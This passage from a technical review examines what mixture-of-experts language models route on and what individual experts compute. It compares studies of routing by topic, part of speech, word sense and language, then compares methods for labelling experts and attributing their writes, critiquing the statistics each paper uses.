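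All three models choose experts separately for each token. Zhang and colleagues report in their survey that models that choose once for a whole input tend to group experts by topic or discourse structure, while models that choose for each token form finer groups that often match parts of speech. This is expected because a router that makes one choice per input can respond only to properties of the whole input.

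*RouterInterp* (2026), a more recent study, suggests that the domain labels may be too coarse. It repeats Mixtral's test on a newer model, using the ratio from Bayes' rule, and finds that the ratio is close to 1 or below it for most pairs of an expert and a Pile subset. The ratios must average to 1 when weighted by subset size, so the values below 1 imply that some pairs are above 1. *RouterInterp* proposes that one expert handles many small, unrelated subjects. If those subjects are spread across the subsets in proportion to subset size, the counts will be flat even though the expert is selective. OLMoE's family and measurement experts show how narrow such subjects can be. Flat counts for "biology" or "philosophy" are therefore weak evidence against specialization by subject.

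### Parts of speech

Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, tested directly whether routing depends on syntax. They ran 5,000 English sentences with labelled parts of speech through six models. For each part of speech in each layer, they found the k busiest experts and computed the share of its tokens that those experts handled. Uniform routing would again give k/N. They also trained a small network to predict a token's part of speech from its expert path alone.

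| Model | Even routing | Measured share | Ratio | Accuracy from expert path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 25.0% | 51.9% | 2.1 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25.0% | 50.2% | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12.5% | 48.5% | 3.9 | 0.89 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 48.8% | 3.9 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 9.4% | 43.6% | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 6.7% | 38.9% | 5.8 | 0.82 |

(DBRX and Phi-3.5-MoE, from Databricks and Microsoft, have 16 experts per layer and run four and two of them.)

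Every model is well above its baseline, but the ranking depends on how the measured share is compared with the baseline. Antoine and colleagues subtract the baseline, which puts OLMoE first, while dividing by it puts Qwen1.5-MoE first. Mixtral and DBRX come last either way. The effect is strongest for punctuation. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 84.5 per cent of it.

An expert that receives many tokens of every kind would raise these shares for every part of speech. Antoine and colleagues' second measure avoids this by comparing the mix of parts of speech that each expert receives with the mix in the whole corpus. The average divergence was 0.21 for DBRX, 0.23 for Mixtral and 0.73 for Qwen1.5-MoE. The six models fall in nearly the same order as they do by ratio, so uneven load can't be the whole explanation.

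Guessing each word's most common part of speech gives an accuracy of 0.91, so the accuracies in the last column are less impressive than they look. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so an expert path that identified the word would also identify its part of speech. Antoine and colleagues split their data by token, so the same words could appear in both training and testing. Their results show that routing correlates with parts of speech, but not that it carries syntactic information beyond the word's identity.

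### The same word in different contexts

Keeping a word fixed while changing the rest of the sentence helps separate the effect of the word from the effect of its context. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares the experts selected for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", using a model with 1,024 experts per layer. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared experts divided by the number in either set, was 14.3 per cent in the first two layers compared and 33.3 per cent in the third.

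The paper describes the expert paths as 86 per cent different, which overstates the change. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard overlap of 14.3 per cent share a quarter of their members, and with an overlap of 33.3 per cent they share half. Two small random sets from 1,024 experts would share almost nothing, so the word still has a strong influence on routing. The test uses only one word and one pair of phrases, with no second river sentence to show how much any change of wording would alter the experts. The result differs from that of the "apple" test in gpt-oss-20b, where the first layer used largely the same experts in both contexts.

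Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and better controlled experiment in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word, with the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others. Each prompt asked what the word meant in its sentence, and was followed by the start of an answer that repeated the word. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-R1, which runs 8 of 256 routed experts per token, and the much smaller DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

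Two sets of k experts chosen at random from N have k²/N experts in common on average. Olson and colleagues correct for this with the score

score = (o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where o is the number of experts that the two sets share. The score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. If DeepSeek-R1 used four of the same eight experts for both sentences, the score would be 0.48. If Mixtral used one of the same two, the score would be only 0.33, because chance alone produces more overlap in a layer with eight experts.

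In all six models, the overlap was higher when the word had the same meaning in both sentences. The average gap was statistically significant but only a few hundredths of a point. In a second experiment, Olson and colleagues kept the sentence fixed and replaced the word. In "My last show was glorious!", they replaced "glorious" with "splendid", which has an equivalent meaning, or "notable", which does not. In all six models, equivalent words shared more experts with the original than non-equivalent words did.

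Routing therefore responds to meaning, but much less than to the word itself. Part of the effect may come from topic, since two sentences that use "bank" in the financial sense are more likely to be about similar things. Mixtral shows the effect even though Jiang and colleagues found almost no topic pattern in its routing. Comparing paired sentences can reveal small shifts that disappear in totals over a whole domain.

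### Languages

Translations allow a similar comparison between languages, because the content stays the same. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same sentences in English and 12 other languages through OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Phi-3.5-MoE and gpt-oss-20b. For each sentence and layer, they averaged the router's probabilities over all tokens, then measured the divergence between the English average and that of each other language on a scale from 0 to 1. Before comparing layers, they corrected for the fact that routers in later layers concentrate their probabilities on fewer experts, which affects how large the divergence can be.

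Divergence from English was high in the first and last layers and much lower in the middle, most clearly in Qwen3. In OLMoE, trained mainly on English, the pattern appeared for French and Chinese but not for most of the other languages. Phi-3.5-MoE was an exception in its first layer, which used the same few experts for every language.

The better a model understood a language, the more closely its routing in the middle layers matched its routing for English. Bandarkar and colleagues measured understanding with a reading test based on the same passages. In the middle layers, the correlation between test accuracy and divergence from English was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE and between −0.4 and −0.6 in gpt-oss-20b. For Bambara, which the models understood barely better than chance, divergence stayed high at every depth. So the middle layers are language-neutral only for languages the model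 has learned reasonably well. Even in these layers, related languages such as Bengali and Assamese had more similar routing, so routing there still depends partly on language.

Bandarkar and colleagues also looked for individual experts that ran more often on one kind of text than on general English text, by at least 30 percentage points. No expert in any of the four models met this condition both for a non-English language and for mathematics or medicine. They take this as evidence that language and task skills are separate. But a strict threshold selects few experts, which makes overlap unlikely. One of their experiments selected only 22 mathematics experts from the 3,584 in Qwen3's middle layers. The number of "language experts" in a model also depends on the cut-off researchers choose. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) counts an expert as exclusive to a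 language if that language accounts for more than a chosen share of its routing frequency, and counts any other frequently used expert as shared.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reached the most sceptical conclusion in *The Illusion of Specialization*. They argue that a small "standing committee" of experts in each layer receives much of the routing weight, whatever the domain. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains. They counted an expert as a committee member if it was among the top k in more than 80 per cent of the domains and had a high, stable rank. Committees had one to five members and received up to 70.5 per cent of a layer's routing weight. The average Jaccard overlap between the top k experts of different domains was about 0.87.

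These results depend heavily on which tokens they used. By default, they recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt, and a multiple-choice prompt usually ends with the same few words, whatever the subject. The experiment may therefore have compared nearly the same token in nine domains, and routing by token identity would then be enough to produce a committee. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found a similar convergence in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, where chat formatting appeared to be one cause.

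The figures for concentration point the same way. Wang, Xu and colleagues report average Gini coefficients of 0.896 for OLMoE, 0.921 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.947 for Qwen3, where 0 means that all experts receive equal weight and values near 1 mean that a few receive almost everything. But if a single token divides its weight equally among k experts and the rest count as zero, the Gini coefficient is already

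1 − k/N

The formula gives 0.875, 0.906 and 0.938 for the three models. The measured values are only 0.01 to 0.02 higher, as expected if nearly the same k experts ran for every prompt. The formula gives higher values for Qwen3 simply because Qwen3 runs a smaller share of its experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead suggest that larger pools of experts increase the dominance of a few.

They repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages and again found small committees, but most of the members were different. Across the 14 layers they report for web text, the committees have 28 members in total, and only eight of these also belong to the same layer's committee on the exam. Chance would produce about one match, so a few experts do seem to be important for both kinds of text, but the committees still depend on the input.

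Wang, Xu and colleagues also propose that the committee handles reasoning and syntax while other experts handle specialist knowledge. They observed that words such as "the" and "which" repeatedly activated committee members in at least three domains, while technical terms rarely had stable experts. Word frequency matters here too, because "the" occurs in every domain, while a chemical symbol seldom occurs in three and so has little chance of meeting the three-domain condition.

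### What routing follows at each depth

In the first layers, routing depends mostly on the token. Antoine and colleagues used expert paths to predict part of speech in DBRX, DeepSeekMoE and Phi-3.5-MoE, and their predictions suffered more when they removed the choices made in early layers than those made in late layers. The high divergence between languages at this depth may also be largely due to tokens, since a sentence and its translation share few of them. OLMoE's arXiv expert and the "bank" test show that context can matter this early.

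In the middle layers, language matters least and context matters most. Olson and colleagues found their largest differences between word meanings there. Jiang and colleagues measured how often neighbouring tokens in Mixtral have at least one expert in common. By chance this would happen

1 − (6/8 × 5/7) ≈ 46 per cent

of the time, because the second token's two experts would both have to come from the six that the first token did not use. The measured rates were 45 to 50 per cent in the first layer, 62 to 67 per cent in the middle and 45 to 54 per cent in the last. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words with much the same context, so the higher rate in the middle is hard to explain by token identity. Uneven load would also raise it, but Mixtral's experts receive nearly equal shares.

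Topic also affects routing most in the middle layers. Bandarkar and colleagues compared English medical and mathematical text with general English text and found that routing diverged most there, the reverse of the pattern for languages. The divergence was weaker than for languages. It also includes the effect of differences in vocabulary, so the evidence for topic is less secure than the evidence for word meaning.

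In the last layers, routing becomes associated with the token the model is about to produce. Muennighoff and colleagues found that OLMoE's later layers were more specialized by predicted token than by input token. This would explain why the divergence between languages rises again, because the model must now choose words in a particular language. Bandarkar and colleagues found that tokens in the same non-English sentence shared many more experts in these layers than tokens in an English sentence did. This suggests that only a few late experts serve languages other than English.

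### What counts leave out

A high count shows that an expert often runs on a certain kind of token, but any other expert in the layer might have computed the same thing. Top-k counts also give equal weight to an expert that dominates the layer's update and one that barely contributes. Averaging the router's probabilities, as Bandarkar and colleagues do, helps with the second problem, but it leaves out the length and direction of the expert's output.

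The same expert can use different neurons for different kinds of text. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tests this by selecting the most important neurons for each domain. For any one token, the router applies the same gate weight to every neuron in an expert. If domains differed only in routing, an expert's neurons would therefore keep the same order of importance in every domain, and only the number selected would change. This implies a minimum overlap between the neurons selected for different domains. The measured overlap is below that minimum, so domains also differ in which neurons they use within an expert. An expert could thus receive the same share of tokens from two kinds of text and still use different neurons for each.

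An expert can also receive tokens from every subject and still promote a narrow set of next tokens. Herbst and colleagues found this when they measured specialization from experts' outputs.

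## What individual experts read and write

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about what a single expert does. Herbst and colleagues conclude that an expert performs one narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. *RouterInterp* concludes that an expert handles a mixture of unrelated subjects. Both papers cover OLMoE, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference. It more likely arises because Herbst and colleagues describe experts by their largest writes, while *RouterInterp* describes them by the tokens they receive.

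### Probing neurons for single concepts

Herbst and colleagues first studied neurons. For a concept such as "this token is in a denominator", they collected tokens that fit the concept and tokens that didn't, and found the k neurons whose average activation differed most between the two groups. Then they trained a simple classifier to recognize the concept from those k activations. If the classifier needs only one neuron, the network has something close to a dedicated neuron for the concept. If it needs 32, the concept is spread across many neurons, as superposition would predict.

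They probed six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones for 58 concepts from four areas: parts of speech, LaTeX, computer code and surface features such as capital letters. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). Classifiers consistently scored higher on experts than on dense layers, and the gap was largest when they used a single neuron. Scores were higher for OLMoE than for the dense OLMo-7B, which uses several times as many parameters per token. They were also higher for models with sparser routing, with Qwen3-30B-A3B scoring above Mixtral.

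The comparison favours models with many experts, however. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues kept the best layer of a dense model, but the best expert from any layer of a mixture-of-experts model. OLMo-7B therefore has 32 candidates, Mixtral 256, OLMoE 1,024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B 6,144. The highest of 6,144 noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of 32 even when the typical probe is no better. The models with sparser routing also have more candidates, so selection could produce part of the trend. The results show that OLMoE has a very clean neuron somewhere in the model for most of the concepts, but they give little evidence about a typical neuron in a typical expert.

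A second difference may raise the experts' scores. Herbst and colleagues balanced positive and negative examples for each concept, then kept only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert under test. If the router tends to send the concept's tokens to that expert, most of the remaining examples could be positive. If nine in ten were positive, a classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.95.

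### A toy model of superposition

There is a theoretical reason to expect cleaner neurons in experts. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained tiny networks to compress and rebuild a list of 100 numbers. Each number stood for a feature and was often zero. The dense network had 20 dimensions for storing the features. The mixture-of-experts networks divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and ran 1, 2 or 5 of them.

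In a dense network, any two features that share a dimension can interfere when both are present. If only one expert runs, features stored in different experts can't interfere, so each expert has fewer features to keep apart. Chaudhari and colleagues measured the number of features per dimension, where a value above 1 indicates superposition. The value was highest in the dense network and fell towards 1 as the number of experts grew. They describe the networks with less superposition as more monosemantic. This is a looser use of the word than one concept per neuron, because two perpendicular features don't interfere even if each involves several neurons.

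Herbst and colleagues cite this work as evidence that superposition falls as routing becomes sparser. In the comparison above, though, the share of experts that ran stayed between 20 and 25 per cent, and only the number and size of the experts changed. Chaudhari and colleagues varied the share in smaller networks, which had one, two or three experts and ran one of them. Superposition also fell there as experts were added, but the total number of parameters rose too.

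The formula for the measure leaves another doubt:

features per dimension = (1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖² / m

Here ‖Wₑ‖² is the sum of the squared weights in expert e, which roughly counts the features it stores, and m is its number of dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues define pₑ both as the probability that the expert runs and as its average gate weight. The probabilities add up to k, so dividing by k gives a proper average. The gate weights already add up to 1, so dividing them by k would halve the result for networks that ran two experts and reduce it to a fifth for those that ran five, regardless of what the networks had learned. The comparison between the dense network and the one that ran a single expert holds under either definition.

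The mixture-of-experts networks had less superposition than the dense network but rebuilt their input less accurately at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. Across 100 networks with ten experts each and ordinary random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature free of superposition, and another 387 stored exactly one. The router used these experts for 9.6 per cent of all inputs, 17.9 per cent of inputs where their feature was present and 67.2 per cent of inputs where it was the only feature present. In the toy networks, then, the inputs an expert receives tend to match what it stores. However, the artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike the features of real text.

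### Labels from the largest writes

Herbst and colleagues next tried to describe whole experts in words. They ranked tokens by the length of the write, since the gate weight alone leaves out the size of the expert's output:

size of write = gᵢ ‖Eᵢ(n)‖

Each expert's label was based on the 40 passages in which it made its largest single writes, out of about 62,500 passages of 32 tokens each (two million tokens in total). A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, read 20 of the 40, along with the tokens that the expert promoted according to the logit lens, and wrote a one-sentence label. To test the label, the same model had to pick out ten more of the expert's top passages, mixed with ten top passages from other experts in the layer.

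Most labels scored above 0.8 in the layers tested, which were eight in OLMoE and three each in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5. Some experts deal with word formation, such as one in OLMoE's layer 1 that continues chemical names after "-amine". An expert in ERNIE-4.5 promotes likely continuations after "and" and "or". Others have a recognizable subject. One in OLMoE's layer 4 promotes patent vocabulary, and one in Qwen3's layer 44 handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran.

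Some labels fail even for an expert's largest writes. One expert in OLMoE's layer 15 is active before ordinary verbs that follow words such as "to" and "can". Its sample happened to include "defeat" and "prevail", so the label covered only verbs of achievement. Using that label, the scorer found only one in ten valid cases, rejecting "pull" and "call" among others. Other labels are too vague. Several experts in OLMoE's layer 1 have labels like "mid-word tokens in proper nouns and technical terms", which may be accurate but don't distinguish an expert from its neighbours.

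Herbst and colleagues tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output by generating new prompts from them. Each prompt had a trigger word, on which the expert should run, and a target word, which it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They tested ten random experts in each of three OLMoE layers, with 20 prompts per expert, and ranked the layer's experts by direct logit attribution, which estimates how much each expert's write raises the target's score. In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight.

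Ranking in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer and any selected expert with a positive contribution is among them. The control is weak too. On prompts written for other experts, the expert under test did not run in 80 per cent of cases, which Herbst and colleagues take as support for the labels. But each OLMoE expert is inactive for 87.5 per cent of tokens on average, so 80 per cent is no better than chance. The first-place rankings are stronger evidence, but they show attribution, not causation, since nobody removed an expert to see whether the prediction changed. Other experts might have promoted the same word in its absence.

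### Tokens received and tokens promoted

Herbst and colleagues also compared experts without labels. They grouped OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of tokens with similar output vectors, and varied the number of clusters from 10 to 5,000. One cluster in the 10-cluster grouping contains fragments of word stems, while one in the 5,000-cluster grouping contains "bee", "bees" and "Honey". For each expert, they recorded how the tokens it received were distributed over the clusters, and did the same for the tokens its output promoted under the logit lens.

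They measured how far each distribution P departs from the layer's average Q with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The score is 0 when the expert matches the layer's average and 1 when the two have no clusters in common. Small samples can produce a difference by chance, so Herbst and colleagues subtracted the score that a random sample of the same size would get in their plots. Three OLMoE experts from their case studies illustrate the results:

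| Expert | Received, 10 clusters | Received, 5,000 clusters | Promoted, 10 clusters | Promoted, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives a fairly ordinary mix of tokens and promotes a narrow set, while the names expert receives distinctive fragments of names and promotes varied tokens. Across OLMoE, specialization in the tokens that experts promote rises sharply in the late layers, where scores are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues infer that late experts perform precise tasks rather than represent broad domains.

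Part of that rise comes from the measure itself, because splitting clusters further can raise the divergence but never lower it. Suppose half of the tokens that a layer promotes are symbols and half are words, and the same is true of one of its experts. With one cluster for symbols and one for words, the expert scores 0. If the symbols are then split into brackets and commas, and the layer promotes both equally while the expert promotes only brackets, the score becomes 0.16. Separate clusterings don't nest exactly, but the same tendency applies, so a domain expert is also expected to score higher at 5,000 clusters. The gap between columns with the same number of clusters, such as 0.065 against 0.349 for the bracket expert, is more informative.

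The low scores for received tokens may also understate how specialized an expert's inputs are, because the clusters are based only on the token itself and not on its context. The games expert, for example, mostly receives words such as "and" and "into" when game terms are likely to follow. Its inputs might look much narrower if they were grouped by subject.

### Describing the tokens an expert receives

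*RouterInterp* argues that each expert in a layer must handle several "micro-domains", or narrow subjects and constructions, because text contains far more of them than the layer has experts. The domain hypothesis is that an expert's micro-domains are related, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, while the superposed specialization hypothesis is that they are unrelated.

A linear router can select one expert for unrelated inputs. If one coordinate of the state marks injuries and another marks electronic components, a router row of (1, 1) gives a high score to tokens with either property. *RouterInterp* describes such an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b. The expert receives "bruised" and "blister", "diode" and "resistor", the last pieces of brand names, and punctuation in code and legal citations.

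The paper gives two reasons why training might favour such mixtures. One is that they reduce interference. Injuries and diodes rarely occur in the same context, so an expert can reuse its neurons for both with little confusion, whereas anatomy and disease often occur together. This argument leaves out a reason why training might instead group related subjects, which is that they share knowledge a single expert could learn once.

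The other reason is load balancing. When the penalty covers only a few sequences, as in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues, it spreads each subject over many experts. *RouterInterp* points out that OLMoE's batches of 4 million tokens are a tiny fraction of its training data, but a batch that large can still contain many subjects.

To test the two hypotheses, *RouterInterp* uses sparse autoencoders to split the state into features, then estimates how much each feature helps an expert get selected. An expert enters the top k when its score exceeds that of the lowest-ranked expert it has to beat, and the paper calculates how much this margin would shrink without the feature. Features that help mainly on tokens the expert receives rank highest. A language model then describes each feature, and an algorithm groups the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.

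If an expert had a single domain, its 20 best features would fall into one cluster. If its features were scattered at random, they would occupy

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

clusters on average. The measured averages were 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more alike than a random set, but far too varied for one cluster.

Both reference points are rough. A real domain such as medicine could span several of the 50 clusters, so a value of 1 is a very strict test of the domain hypothesis. The 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would lower it and put the measured values closer to chance. The method also assigns each feature to only one expert, so if several experts respond to chemistry, only one can keep a given chemistry feature, and the others may look less coherent than they are. Shuffling the same features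 among the experts and repeating the count would give a better baseline.

*RouterInterp* also reports that the F1 score for predicting routing in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b rises from 0.28 with one feature per token to 0.79 with 128. Routing clearly depends on many features, but describing a single broad domain might also take many features. The paper suggests that expert paths could be easier to interpret than single experts.

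To describe each expert from its features, *RouterInterp* gives a language model examples for 45 features per expert. The examples for each feature include passages in which the router selected the expert and passages in which the feature was present but the router didn't select the expert. A second model then uses the description to predict whether the expert runs in new passages. The average F1 was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert.

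These descriptions are the best of those tested, but they are still incomplete. In one version on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall was 0.64, so more than half of the positive predictions were wrong and about a third of the true cases were missed. An unreliable scorer is probably not the main cause of these errors, because two people who did the same task on 150 examples agreed with each other 81 per cent of the time, and people agreed with the scoring model 86 per cent of the time.

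### Why the scores differ

*RouterInterp* also applied its own test to the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues. The labels scored 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE, where even the token list scored higher. For 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. Herbst and colleagues report scores above 0.8, but their test differs from this one in several ways.

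| | Herbst and colleagues | *RouterInterp* |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that represent the expert | Those with its largest writes | Any in which it runs |
| Basis for the description | 20 passages and the promoted tokens | Passages grouped by 45 features |
| Positive examples in the test | 10 of 20 | 15 of 100 |
| F1 for always answering "yes" | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Reported F1 | Above 0.8 for most experts | 0.60 (OLMoE), 0.49 (gpt-oss-20b) |

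The share of positive examples alone makes a large difference to F1. A label that matches 90 per cent of an expert's passages and 10 per cent of all others has an F1 of 0.90 when there are equal numbers of each. With 15 positives and 85 negatives, the same label would produce 13.5 correct matches and 8.5 false ones on average, and its F1 would drop to 0.73. The scoring model in *RouterInterp* was also stricter, because it had to reject passages that only shared a word with the description.

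These differences probably don't account for the whole drop. Herbst and colleagues wrote and tested their labels on 40 passages out of about 62,500, taken from the extreme end of each expert's behavior. A load-balanced OLMoE expert receives about an eighth of all tokens. Role-playing games make up far less than an eighth of ordinary text, so unless the games expert runs far less often than average, most of its tokens must come from text about other things. Its label can therefore describe its largest writes correctly without predicting when it runs.

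The two accounts are compatible because an expert could make large, consistent writes in one kind of context and smaller, more varied ones elsewhere. This is an inference, since neither paper measured how the mixture of features changes with the size of the write. *RouterInterp* does not establish whether an expert receives unrelated inputs because they need the same computation or because the expert can perform several computations.

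### Evidence from features and neurons in the write

Newer work examines the output side without relying on a few extreme passages. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the combined output of the experts in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Because that output is a sum, they could divide the activation of each active feature exactly among the experts that ran:

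activation = Σ gᵢ (w · Eᵢ(n)) + b

Here w is the direction the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, and b is a constant. They then averaged each expert's share of the positive contributions over 1.5 billion tokens.

In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to an active feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive total on average, while the largest gate weight averaged only 23 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if its average share over the text is at least 20 per cent. Between 57 and 62 per cent of features had exactly one dominant expert.

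Some experts had a clear theme. For one in layer 30, 86.7 per cent of the features it dominated concerned Java programming, compared with 1.9 per cent of a random sample from the other experts. For a geometry expert, the corresponding figures were 78.1 and 2.0 per cent. Another expert combined two unrelated themes, algorithms and physical exercise. Mixed experts therefore exist on the output side too, though *SAE Interprets MoE* doesn't report how common they are.

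These results show that narrow specialization in what experts write can extend well beyond 40 passages, but they may make experts look more specialized than they are. Zhuo and colleagues count only the features that an expert dominates, which leaves out its smaller contributions to other features. They also acknowledge that an autoencoder can split one concept into several features. If two experts write Java-related updates in slightly different directions, the autoencoder might learn a separate Java feature for each, and each feature would then appear to have one dominant expert. With more than a million features per layer, many such splits are possible.

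A mixed expert can also be orderly if it uses different neurons for different kinds of text. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* ranks neurons by the size of their contribution to the residual stream, including the gate weight, and selects the top 6.25 per cent in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind shared 58 to 74 per cent of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 per cent. Format mattered as well as subject. Multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same kind of material shared only 35 per cent of their top neurons, averaged over several cut-offs.

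The neurons selected for only one kind of text were concentrated in certain experts. For a typical kind, 13 to 23 per cent of a layer's experts held 66 to 83 per cent of these neurons. Those experts also tended to receive more of that text, but they still processed other kinds. Such an expert uses partly different neurons for each kind, which reduces the need for the neuron reuse assumed in the interference argument.

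What an expert writes can also change while its intake stays the same. The paper reports that during some periods of OLMoE's training, no more than 5 per cent of the routing load moved between experts, while the ranking of neurons by importance changed considerably, mostly within experts. So although OLMoE's routing settled early, its experts may not yet have settled into their final functions.

Researchers could test the proposed reconciliation directly on OLMoE, which Herbst and colleagues and *RouterInterp* both studied. For each expert, they would sort all the tokens it receives into ten bands by the size of its write, produce a label from each band, and test every label on every band with the same scorer and the same share of positive examples. They would also count the clusters of features in each band, using equal numbers of tokens. If the reconciliation is right, labels from the top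 band should score well there and progressively worse in lower bands, and the number of clusters should grow as the writes shrink. If the top band were as mixed as the rest, the high scores Herbst and colleagues reported would be due more to an easy test than to narrow experts.

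## Attributing and comparing what each expert writes

Herbst and colleagues labelled each expert from its largest writes. These writes show where an expert changes the state most, but not whether the change helped the prediction or how much credit belongs to the other experts that ran. Researchers assign credit with four measures, which can rank the same experts differently.

### Exact credit within a layer

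Within one layer, credit is simple because the update y is the sum of the writes, wᵢ = gᵢEᵢ(n). Any linear measurement of the update therefore divides exactly among the experts. For example, one can measure how far each write points along the total update:

share of expert i = (wᵢ · y) / ‖y‖²

The shares add up to 1. In the first case of the two-dimensional example, Expert 1 writes (0, 1.462) and Expert 2 writes (0.269, −0.269). Their shares of the update (0.269, 1.193) are 1.17 and −0.17, so Expert 2 partly cancels Expert 1. Zhuo and colleagues relied on the same additivity when they divided each feature's activation among experts.

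Credit is harder to divide among the experts after the layer, because the final normalization divides the whole state by a number that depends on every write, and later layers respond nonlinearly to their input. To show how the four measures handle this, we assume that the example's layer is the last one in the model, that the learned factors in the final normalization are 1, and that the correct next token is "dog".

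| Measure | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Write size | 1.46 | 0.38 |
| Direct logit attribution for "dog" | +0.82 | −0.15 |
| Gain in log-probability of "dog" | +0.32 | −0.29 |
| Change in loss when the write is deleted | +0.52 | −0.09 |

Expert 1's value is more than five times Expert 2's on the second measure, but on the third the two values are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

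### Write size

The size of a write is gᵢ‖Eᵢ(n)‖, the length of the vector that the expert adds. To rank experts over a text, researchers have to average this quantity, and the choice of tokens matters. *REAP the Experts* (2025), which uses write size to decide which experts to remove from a trained model, averages only over the tokens Tᵢ for which expert i runs:

score = (1/|Tᵢ|) Σ gᵢ ‖Eᵢ(n)‖

Ranking experts by average write size can give different results depending on which tokens are included. Suppose one expert runs on 1 per cent of tokens with writes of size 5, and another runs on 20 per cent with writes of size 0.5. Averaged over all tokens, their scores are 0.05 and 0.10, so the second ranks higher. Averaged over only the tokens each expert runs on, the scores are 5 and 0.5, so the first ranks higher. Whether the score includes the gate weight also matters. *UMoE* (2026) compared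 ways of choosing which experts to keep for a target domain and found that the output norm without the gate weight worked less well.

The size of an expert's write doesn't show whether it supports or opposes the correct token, because size ignores direction. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, showed how much this matters for single neurons in dense models. For each factual question, they used each of eight scores to pick ten feed-forward neurons, set those neurons' parameters to zero and ran the model again. In Llama-7B, the correct answer had an average probability of 21.5 per cent before any neurons were removed. Removing the neurons with the largest contributions by size left it at 22.6 per cent. It fell to 10.8 per cent when the neurons were picked by a score similar to direct logit attribution, and to 9.2 per cent when they were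 picked by the gain in log-probability. Size may still be useful for finding experts that change the state in other ways, which this test didn't measure.

Sizes are also hard to compare between layers. When *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed single experts from OLMoE, the average displacement of the state was 41 times larger in the last layer than in the first. Ranking all the model's experts by size would therefore favour late layers. The score also misses interactions because it rates each expert alone. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) points out this limitation in all such norm-based scores. For example, two large writes that cancel each other out would both score highly.

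### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution adds the missing direction. It divides the write by the root mean square of the actual final state and then projects it onto the output vector of token t:

DLA(wᵢ, t) = [γ ⊙ wᵢ / rms(h_final)] · W_U[t]

Here γ is the list of learned factors in the final normalization. Because the normalization divides every write by the same number, the contributions of all experts, all attention updates and the token embedding add up exactly to the token's logit.

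But a share of the logit is not the amount by which the logit would change without the write. Removing a write also changes the root mean square. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compare direct logit attribution with the exact direct effect, which recomputes the normalization:

DE(wᵢ, t) = [Norm(h_final) − Norm(h_final − wᵢ)] · W_U[t]

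In the example, deleting Expert 1's write lowers the "dog" logit by 0.52, less than the write's attribution of 0.82. The deletion also raises the "cat" logit by 0.52, although the write has no "cat" component. Deleting the write shortens the state, so normalization scales up everything left in it.

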